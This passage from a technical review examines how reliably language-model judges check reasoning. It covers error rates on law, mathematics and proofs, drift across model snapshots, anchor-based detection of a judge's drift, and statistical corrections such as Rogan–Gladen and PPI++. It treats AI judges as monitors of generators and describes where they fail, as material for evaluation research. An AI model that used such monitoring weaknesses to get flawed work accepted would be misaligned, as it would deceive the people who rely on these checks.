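Those step-level rates are close to GPT-4.1's 17% and 11% on single steps of school mathematics. But the legal judge made several passes over each step and could use the expert answer, and the legal errors were natural rather than planted, so the similarity is weak evidence that law and mathematics are equally hard to check.

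When Mishra and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, Gemini detected 78% of the faulty steps in one model's arguments, which they describe as comparable to GPT-4o. But Gemini also rejected 79% of the sound steps, so it was no better than chance at telling faulty steps from sound ones.

Newer legal tests mostly cover a narrower task, checking whether a court decision supports the claim that cites it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations with planted errors. Even within this one field, GPT-5.4's false acceptance rate at high reasoning effort was 40% on one collection of documents and 18% on another, while its false alarm rates were similar, at 13% and 14%. Models found obvious errors easily, but their detection rates fell by 16 to 63 percentage points on the hardest ones, where they had to compare the exact claim with the decision.

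Missing support is harder to spot than contradiction. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), GLM-4.7 accepted only 1% of claims that the decision contradicted, but 10% of claims it didn't address. To reject an unaddressed claim, a judge has to establish that nothing in a long document supports it. Judges of mathematical proofs also have trouble noticing when a step or a case is missing.

Other legal studies measure agreement with human graders. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, compares a judge with one human grader at a time and tests whether the judge's grades are at least as close to the other graders' as that human's are. GPT-5.4 mini passed this test against three of five graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's grades on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the human committee's. Agreement helps in deciding whether a judge can replace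 a grader, but it doesn't measure how often the judge accepts bad arguments. None of these four newer studies measures both error rates for a 2026 judge on complete legal arguments.

FindTheFlaws reports both error rates for medicine, but the judges it tested are old models. On exam answers, o3-mini accepted 22% of the flawed ones and rejected none of the 62 sound ones. On sentences about surgery, it accepted 15% of the flawed ones and rejected 6% of the sound ones. These rates don't show how a current model would do on real hospital cases, where there may be no answer key and the patient's record may be incomplete.

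### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether the subject itself matters, researchers would need to keep the following the same:

- the judge's snapshot, its prompt, and whether it sees the correct answer or can run code
- the generator, and whether its errors are natural, planted or chosen because another model missed them
- the amount of text behind each verdict, such as a sentence, a step or a whole chain
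- the rule for missing steps, irrelevant premises and small slips
- the share of invalid chains, or at least a score that doesn't depend on it

Comparisons also need to match problems by difficulty, because judges raise more false alarms on hard problems. Researchers could compare legal and mathematical questions that the judge solves equally often. Tasks would still differ in how easily an answer can be checked, which is why filtering helped more with Sudoku than with factual questions.

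Expert disagreement is harder to control for because it comes partly from the subject itself. FindTheFlaws left out sentences its reviewers disagreed on, about 20% of those on law and surgery and 16% of those on Lojban. These are where a field's conventions are least settled. A fair comparison would report how many items were dropped and have other experts judge the rest.

The law, surgery and Lojban sets come closest to meeting these conditions. In all three, the same models wrote the arguments, the judges had the same prompt, and experts marked every sentence. o3-mini's net discrimination fell from 0.79 on surgery to 0.41 on law, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 0.72 to 0.78. A difference in difficulty alone would not easily explain these opposite changes, so they are reasonable evidence that skill at checking one subject doesn't carry over fully to another. The main weakness is that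 there are only ten law questions, so o3-mini's false acceptance rate is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Forty similar questions would roughly halve that uncertainty.

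## Do results for one model version hold for the next?

Developers have replaced all the judges that Recchia and colleagues tested on law, surgery and Lojban. Readers need to know exactly which model produced an old result before they can tell whether it still applies. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually identified by a date or version number. A general name such as "GPT-4" is less precise, because the provider can change the model behind it. Researchers who use only the general name in March and repeat their test in June may be testing two different models.

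If a model's weights (the numbers that define it) are public, anyone can record a fingerprint of the files and later confirm that they haven't changed. If the model runs only on the provider's computers, users have to trust the provider to keep a dated snapshot and its default settings fixed. Providers also retire snapshots, which makes the original test impossible to repeat. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months at the time.

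A judge's measured error rates can also change when the snapshot stays the same, because of changes in:

- the prompt
- the reasoning budget, meaning how much the judge can write before it gives a verdict
- output parsing, meaning how software extracts the verdict from the judge's reply
- the generators whose reasoning it judges

The prompt alone can determine a judge's scores. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (2026), a workshop paper, ChatGPT scored the same eight saved outputs under three versions of the judging set-up. The average score out of 10 was 0 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. ChatGPT marked all eight outputs as breaking the required structure with the first version and none with the other two. That difference is too large to blame on chance, even with only eight outputs.

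Parsing can cause equally large changes. Suppose a program looks for the word "valid" or "invalid" on the last line of the judge's reply and counts anything else as a rejection. If a new snapshot adds a closing line after its verdict, the program will record a false alarm for every valid chain, even if the judge's verdicts are all correct.

### When GPT-4 seemed to forget prime numbers

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. They asked the March and June snapshots whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

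All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, just as a judge that rejects everything gets a perfect score on a test made only of corrupted chains. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested both snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that the default answer had changed and that both snapshots were equally bad at the task.

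Chen and colleagues revised their study that October, adding 500 composite numbers. The table is calculated from their published counts. Net discrimination is the share of composites the model called composite minus the share of primes it called composite.

| Snapshot | Primes called prime | Composites called composite | Accuracy | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 98% | 70% | 84% | 0.69 |
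| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2% | 99.8% | 51% | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 15% | 84% | 50% | −0.01 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 87% | 66% | 76% | 0.57 |

On these numbers, the March version of GPT-4 could tell many composites from primes, and the June version could not. The two tests used different composites, so this need not contradict the reply. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. Roughly 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with such small factors so that a model couldn't take shortcuts like checking the last digit. The March version probably recognised the composites with small factors and guessed "prime" for the rest.

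The revised test therefore shows a real drop in performance with that prompt, though a much smaller one than the first test suggested. It doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost the underlying skill. The June snapshot didn't follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply was 4 characters long, down from 638 for the March snapshot. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the March snapshot's accuracy was 60% and the June snapshot's was 51%, a gap of 9 percentage points, compared with 33 when it did.

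Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Developers often adjust behaviour through further training, and if an ability then seems to be gone, a new prompt may bring it back. This is little help to someone who keeps using the old prompt and doesn't know that the model has changed.

GPT-3.5 improved over the same three months. In March, it tended to answer "No" and then write out steps that ended in "Therefore, 17077 is a prime number", but only the first answer counted. By June, it usually worked through the steps before answering. A judge that must give its verdict before its explanation could also give a verdict that its explanation contradicts.

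The study's coding test had a parsing problem too. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June snapshot added text around the code. The study's first version did not check whether the code itself was correct. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

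### Are newer judges better?

The 2023 study tested models as problem solvers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested the effect of replacing a judge. They compared upgrading to a larger model (Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to 4, 14 and 32 billion) with upgrading to a newer release (MiniMax M2 to M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7).

None of the four datasets tests whether reasoning steps are valid. LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers and tests whether judges can tell which answer in each pair follows the instructions. In PandaLM and Chatbot Arena, people compared pairs of answers on a wide range of subjects. In the fourth, a sample from Judge's Verdict, the judge grades 200 answers to technical support questions on a three-level scale.

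Only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B reliably improved the judges. It raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62% and also helped on Chatbot Arena, and both gains remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. No step from one MiniMax release to the next changed accuracy on the paired datasets by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was no more accurate (77%) than the smallest Qwen3 (78%).

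The study could easily have missed small improvements. If two releases disagreed on 10% of the LLMBar pairs, one would need to be about 3 points more accurate for the difference to be significant, even before the correction. Two releases with similar accuracy can also differ on many verdicts, because they can make mistakes on different pairs.

Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges were less biased but still showed some bias. When they swapped the order of the two answers, Qwen3-1.7B changed its preference 32% of the time and the MiniMax models 12% to 15% of the time. Padding an answer with harmless filler had an effect of 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

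#### Same proposals, different scores

A new release can change how a judge scores in ways that an average doesn't show. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. They fixed each version's weights, the proposals and the prompt. They measured how well each judge separated good proposals from bad ones by the gap, in standard deviations, between its average scores for 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals.

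| Upgrade | Change in average score | Separation of sound from flawed | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly due to chance | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Two of the three newer judges were better than their predecessors at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. The third, Mistral-Small 3.2, was much worse and gave 93% of proposals the same score. Some of the turnover in the top 30% of proposals would have happened without an upgrade, because a judge's scores vary when it scores the same proposal twice. Beyond that variation, the upgrades added 12 points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

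Mistral-Small 3.2's output still depended on what the proposals said. The model's written comments were specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. Its scores spread out somewhat when Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt, and it could still tell good work from bad in a separate test on code reviews. The failure depended on the combination of model, prompt and task, so testing the model on one task would not have shown whether it would fail on another.

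They sort the effects of an upgrade into three kinds. If all the scores move up or down together, users can adjust the cut-off. If the order of the proposals changes, users have to score the old proposals again, because adjusting the old scores can't recover the new order. If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, they shouldn't use it for that task.

The same three effects can occur with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a judge gives each chain an error score and rejects those above a cut-off. The scores for valid and invalid chains form two bell curves, two standard deviations apart, with the cut-off halfway between them. The false alarm and false acceptance rates are then both 16%. If a new version scores everything half a standard deviation more harshly, its false alarm rate rises to 31% and its false acceptance rate falls to 7%. Net discrimination falls only from 0.68 to 0.62,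 so anyone who looks only at that score would miss the change in strictness.

Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 scored their main set of proposals 0.73 standard deviations more strictly than GPT-5.4, and the two commercial snapshots put a third of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. Adjusting the scores reduced that share to 19%. They had estimated the shift at only 0.45 standard deviations from a smaller test set of 48 proposals, so a small test can detect that a judge has become stricter without accurately measuring by how much.

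Zhang and Yang recommend catching such problems before an upgrade by having the judge score a fixed set of proposals of known quality, which takes about 200 calls. They chose the thresholds for this check after seeing some of their results. The check then gave sensible diagnoses for two more pairs of commercial models.

#### What is known about judges of reasoning

The few comparisons of older and newer judges on the same reasoning also gave mixed results. On Hard2Verify's olympiad solutions, GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly better than Sonnet 4. The newer Gemini Flash judge detected about as many broken physics simulations as the older one but was much better at explaining what was wrong with them.

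DeepSeek-V3 rejected 97% of ProofGrid's short formal proofs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected about 67%. The older model was no better than chance at telling sound proofs from flawed ones, while the newer one was somewhat better, with a net discrimination of 0.20. But the false acceptance rate rose from at most 6% to about 23%. The upgrade would therefore have been harmful for someone who needed to keep flawed proofs out, although the older model kept them out only by rejecting nearly everything.

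A model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced safety researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, which is chance, even though they were among the leading models at general tasks for AI agents.

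The intervals on these scores extend about 10 points either way, too wide to rank the models reliably. Baig and colleagues also measured preferences between proposals, not the validity of reasoning steps, and researchers can reasonably disagree about which proposal is better. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing their disagreements. A model could do badly on TASTE and still be good at finding a false step in a proof.

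### Has the judge changed, or the work?

Suppose a company uses a judge to monitor a generator, and the share of chains the judge rejects rises from 20% to 30%. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether the generator is making more errors or the judge has become stricter.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes checking the judge against anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Every so often, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. A change in the generator can't affect the judge's scores on the anchors, because the anchors and their human scores stay the same. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

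Let y be the judge's score for an anchor and h the human score, both between 0 and 1. Li rescales the gap between them so that it also lies between 0 and 1:

g = (y − h + 1) ÷ 2

Let q be the average of g for the original judge over all the anchors. The method then places a series of imaginary bets that the judge has become harsher. It starts with 1 unit of money and, after each new score, multiplies the total by

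1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the new score is known. A second series bets that the judge has become more lenient, using g − q instead.

If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the bets break even on average. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 units. One of Li's datasets has five kinds of score, such as helpfulness and correctness, and two directions for each makes ten series of bets. If the alarm goes off when any of them reaches 100 units, the chance of a false alarm about the judge is at most 10%.

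This limit holds no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often someone checks the results. Ordinary significance tests lack this property. Li also tried a standard test that checked for a change after every new score, with a 5% error rate each time. This test raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Suppose q is 0.5, the bet size is 1, and a new judge is harsher, so g is always 0.4. Each bet multiplies the total by 1.1, and the total passes 100 units after 49 scores. If the judge scores one anchor for every five ordinary items, the alarm goes off after 245 ordinary items. Detection usually takes longer because real scores vary.

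A second test monitors the scores for new work. If it detects a fall in quality, the method waits for a set number of items (300 in most of the tests below) to see whether the anchors also raise an alarm. If they do, the method attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the work.

#### How well it worked

Li tested the method on human ratings of chatbot responses and summaries, which don't measure whether reasoning is valid. Li also replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash and called this a silent version bump. The swap is a larger change than most silent updates, because the two models come from different product lines, but it moved the average scores by no more than 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

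With 200 anchors and a check after every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot responses and 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and a check after every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Detecting small changes in a judge therefore takes many human-scored items.

The method never attributed this change to the work, but that mistake was unlikely because the new judge was mostly more lenient and the test on new work checks only for falling scores. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its scores. The method then attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot responses and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs, the work had also become worse. Attributing the change to the judge counts as correct in those runs too, so users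 still have to check the work after they fix the judge.

The method needs a further change for yes-or-no verdicts. If 1 means "accept" for the judge and "valid" for the human label, a false acceptance gives a gap of +1 and a false alarm a gap of −1, so these errors can cancel out. Suppose the anchors are 100 valid chains and 100 invalid ones. The original judge makes 10 false alarms and 30 false acceptances, and a new one makes 25 and 45. Both have the same average gap, so the bets would still break even, although net discrimination has fallen from 0.60 to 0.30. Separate bets for valid and invalid chains would detect the change.

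### Which published results are out of date?

Most of the detailed error rates for judges of reasoning come from models that their developers have since replaced. The table lists some of the main results and gives examples of later models from the same developers.

| Study and subject | Judges tested | Examples of later models |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, natural errors in mathematics | GPT-4o, o1-mini | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 |
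| FindTheFlaws, several subjects | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Mishra and colleagues, legal reasoning | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Hard2Verify, first results | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| C2-Faith, planted errors | o4-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
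| VerifierBench, advanced proofs | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 |

A recently published study may test older models. C2-Faith came out in 2026 but tested models from 2025. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, also from 2026, based some of its most striking results on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

Averages over several judges can mix old and new models. The eight judges in the September 2026 physics study had an average balanced accuracy of 0.64 when they didn't see the correct answer. Without the three oldest (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B), the average is 0.69. The best judge, Fable 5, scored 0.84, so the average is a poor measure of what a current judge can do.

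#### Why old error rates may be too high or too low

False acceptance rates measured on older models may greatly overstate how often current judges miss errors. On Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 accepted 80% of the flawed solutions and GPT-5 only 6%, so the older model's result does not describe language-model judges in general.

False acceptance rates measured on older generators may be too low for current ones, because stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. In Zhou and colleagues' study, switching to a stronger generator raised one judge's false acceptance rate by 51 percentage points. A judge that did well on solutions from a 2024 model may therefore do much worse on those from a 2026 model.

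Both effects can exceed 50 percentage points, so there is no safe general rule about which is larger. The table uses invented false acceptance rates for two judges and two generators to show how a test could separate the effects.

| | Older generator's errors | Newer generator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Older judge** | 30% | 60% |
| **Newer judge** | 15% | 35% |

The newer judge is better with both generators, but a company that upgraded its judge and generator together would see its false acceptance rate rise from 30% to 35%. If researchers tested the newer judge only on the older generator's work, they would report 15% and make the new system look much safer than it is. The reported rate could be even lower if the newer judge had seen the old test in training.

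False alarm rates depend more on how hard the problems are. As people give models harder problems, an old estimate of the false alarm rate may become too low even if the judge stays the same.

Judges may also struggle to compare one generator with its successor. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' agreement with people was very low when the systems being compared performed similarly. A judge that can tell a strong generator from a weak one may therefore be unable to tell whether a new version is better than the last.

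Some findings seem less tied to particular models. In the physics study, all seven judges that received false reference answers, including Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts towards those answers. Reliance on a supplied answer is therefore unlikely to be a weakness of older judges only, although the size of the effect varied and future models may differ.

Testing a new judge on old reasoning chains is fairly easy because researchers can reuse the expert labels, as Wang, Singh and colleagues did with the labels from Hard2Verify. Testing judges on chains from a new generator takes more work because experts first have to find and label the errors in its reasoning.

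## How should known error rates be reported and used?

If a judge accepts 66% of a large set of reasoning chains, anyone who knows its two error rates can use that figure to calculate the share of chains that are valid.

Let v be the share of chains that are valid, a the false alarm rate and f the false acceptance rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − a of the valid chains and a share f of the invalid ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

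p = v(1 − a) + (1 − v)f

Solving for v gives

v = (p − f) ÷ (1 − a − f)

The denominator is the judge's net discrimination, J. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

If a judge accepts 90% of valid chains, 30% of invalid ones and 66% of all chains, the true share of valid chains is (0.66 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. The raw acceptance rate is therefore 6 percentage points too high. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a judge with the same error rates and show that the raw rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the chains are valid and too low when more are.

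The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the judge's false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 40% and nobody notices. If 60% of the chains are still valid, the judge now accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of them. Correcting this with the old rate gives (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 67%, so the generator appears to have improved by 7 points.

### How many chains to label by hand

To measure the error rates, people have to label some chains as valid or invalid and compare the judge's verdicts with their labels. The small size of this labelled set is often the main source of uncertainty. If the judge reads n chains, and people have labelled m₁ valid and m₀ invalid ones, the 95% margin of error for v is roughly

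1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − v)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + v²a(1 − a)/m₁] ÷ J

With 1,000 judged chains and 100 labelled chains of each kind, the example's estimate is 60% plus or minus 10 points. An ordinary interval around the raw acceptance rate would run from 63% to 69% and exclude the true value. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary verdicts to each count to make the interval more reliable in small samples. In their simulations with this judge, the adjusted interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, and the ordinary one almost never did.

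With the same 200 labels, judging more chains can narrow the margin to about 8 points but no further.

Lee and colleagues suggest that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide. But in their example the judge accepts 30% of chains. With these error rates, that implies almost no chains are valid, so the interval is cut off at zero, which makes it narrower. When 60% of chains are valid, an interval less than 10 points wide requires nearly 600 labels, according to the formula.

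The best split of labels between valid and invalid chains depends on the judge and the chains. Lee and colleagues recommend first labelling about ten of each, estimating the error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. Their rule gives a nearly even split for the example. If the judge accepted only 35% of chains, about three-quarters of the labels should go to invalid ones. But nobody knows which chains are invalid before labelling them. Planting errors would solve this, but judges may catch planted errors more or less often than natural ones.

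A simpler option is to have people label 200 randomly chosen chains and ignore the judge. This gives a margin of error of 7 points, slightly smaller than the correction achieves with the same labels. When a judge's two error rates are equal, the correction can beat hand labels alone only if J is above about 0.71 and the share of valid chains isn't too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on the human preferences in Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

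The correction is more attractive when one set of labels can be used for many batches of chains. The judge's error rates must be the same on the labelled set and the new batch, but the share of valid chains can differ.

### When the judge is barely better than chance

The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. Suppose a judge accepts 55% of valid chains and 45% of invalid ones, which gives a J of 0.10. If noise moves the acceptance rate from 51% to 53%, the estimated share of valid chains rises from 60% to 80%.

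The correction can also produce impossible values. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores were above 100%. The study measured error rates on a full test set and applied them to easier subsets, where the judges made fewer mistakes. A larger sample wouldn't have fixed this, because the entire confidence interval was above 100% for 28 of the 30 scores.

Corrected scores can also be unreliable when there are too few labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, only three labelled items were missing, and three of the four corrected scores were negative.

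If a judge flags no defects in a batch, the correction formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, even when defects are present. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by customer-service agents in which the judge flagged nothing, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Someone who has only the judge's verdicts can't tell such a batch from one without defects.

### Other ways to combine labels and verdicts

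Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with several alternatives. One of these, prediction-powered inference (PPI), takes the judge's acceptance rate on all the chains and subtracts how much the judge overrated the labelled ones on average.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the labelled chains instead:

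estimate = share of labelled chains that are valid + λ × (acceptance rate on unlabelled chains − acceptance rate on labelled chains)

The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people label 200 random chains and find 57% valid, while the judge accepts 64% of those chains and 66% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled chains were probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate should be a little above 57%. For the judge in the example, the best λ is about 0.64, which gives 58%. For a judge that cannot tell valid chains from invalid ones, the best λ is zero, and the estimate uses only the hand labels.

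The table shows the margin of error for the example's judge with 200 randomly chosen labels and an unlimited number of judged chains, calculated from the study's formulas.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Hand labels only | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.6 points |
| PPI | ±5.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points |

For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues show that two further methods match PPI++ in large samples. One is maximum likelihood, which finds the share of valid chains and the judge's error rates that best fit all the data. The other uses the labels to estimate how likely a chain is to be valid given each verdict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of maximum likelihood that constrains the judge's error rates and can let them vary between kinds of output.

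The differences are largest for weak judges. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, when a judge was right 60% of the time on both classes, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 on human preferences between chatbot answers, with 40 to 50 hand labels for each comparison. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, while those from PPI++ and its equivalents were 27 to 30 points wide. However, the same number of hand labels without a judge would give an interval roughly 25 points wide, so these judges seem to have added little or nothing.

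PPI and PPI++ need the labelled chains to be representative, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction does not. If the labelled set is half valid and half invalid but 60% of the new chains are valid, PPI++ gives about 54% for the example's judge, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 60%. So PPI++ is better when people can label a fresh random sample from each generator, and the Rogan–Gladen correction suits an old or deliberately balanced set if the error rates still hold.

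### Comparing two generators

A judge's error rates often change when the generator changes. Suppose two generators both write 60% valid chains, and the same judge accepts 90% of the valid chains from each. It also accepts 30% of the first generator's invalid chains and 40% of the second's. Someone who measures the error rates on the first generator and uses them to correct the results for both will estimate that 60% of the first generator's chains are valid and 67% of the second's.

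In general, if the true false acceptance rate is higher than the assumed one by Δf and the true false alarm rate is higher by Δa, the error in the corrected score is

[(1 − v)Δf − vΔa] ÷ J

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and said whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers alone, using a third of the questions, and applied those rates to both models.

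On biology, Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
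| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake much larger. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, though some of those rejections may have been reasonable, since the labels depended only on the final answer. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to use because the judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09. PPI++ ranked the right model higher but overstated its lead.

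Fiedler recommends measuring J for each generator before sharing error rates between them, and reporting the difference with an interval. Sharing error rates can still mislead when that difference is not statistically significant. On mathematics, Mistral Large's J did not differ significantly between the two generators, and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

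A comparison can also come out right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 2.5 points ahead of Qwen, close to the true lead of 2.6. The verdicts happened to inflate both scores by about the same amount, putting Gemma at 72% instead of 33% and Qwen at 70% instead of 31%.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting two experimental conditions separately gave a difference between −15 and +20 points. A larger labelled set would narrow that range, but researchers would still have to assume that error rates measured on one set of items apply to another. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about successive releases of one system, since each release changes the outputs that a fixed judge assesses.

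*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of how to report a correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. The study gives the counts behind the judge's accuracy on similar pairs (61 of 70) and dissimilar pairs (91 of 94), so anyone can redo the calculation. Its intervals come from resampling both whole papers and the judge's error rates. It also states that the labelled set contained no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so using the same error rates for those pairs is an untested assumption.

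### Choosing a threshold when valid solutions are rare

A corrected score describes a whole set of chains. Someone looking for a few valid proofs among many bad ones has to decide which ones to send to an expert. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measure the cost of those decisions. If experts read every solution that the judge accepts, the average number they read for each valid one they find is

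1 + (1 − v)f ÷ [v(1 − a)]

Suppose one solution in 100 is valid. The table compares the example's judge with three invented alternatives.

| Judge | Accuracy | Valid solutions lost | Expert reviews per valid solution found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (a = 10%, f = 30%) | 70% | 10% | 34 |
| Stricter (a = 50%, f = 5%) | 95% | 50% | 11 |
| Rejects everything | 99% | 100% | none found |
| Accepts everything | 1% | 0% | 100 |

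The most accurate judge is useless here because it never finds a valid solution. The stricter judge saves experts a lot of time but throws away half of the discoveries. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on the false alarm rate, such as 5%, and look for the highest detection rate within it. (They call the false alarm rate the false negative rate, because "valid" is their positive verdict.)

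Limiting false rejections makes sense when an expert will check whatever the judge accepts. The expert then spends some time on each false acceptance, but nobody will recover a valid solution that the judge rejected. For a developer who trains a model on accepted chains without further checks, limiting false acceptances would make more sense.

#### Why more votes stop helping

Adjusting the strictness of a yes-or-no judge requires a score, which can be obtained by asking the judge many times and counting the rejections. Nie and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on Putnam100, a set of 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to university competition problems. With the false alarm rate limited to 5%, the judge detected 41.4% of the invalid solutions with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64. On FirstProof-Eval, a set of research-level proofs, it detected 35.6% with either number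 of votes.

Repeated votes give a more precise estimate of how often the judge rejects a particular solution, but they don't change that rate. If a judge rejects one valid proof 40% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time, more votes will make it more likely that the flawed proof ranks above the valid one.

Fixed voting rules did no better. A rule that rejected a solution if any of 16 votes was against it exceeded the 5% limit on both Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. A rule that required all 16 votes to be against the solution stayed within the limit on Putnam100 but detected only 20% of the invalid solutions.

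Votes from different judges add more information, though less than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21)). In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

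#### Proposing an error, then confirming it

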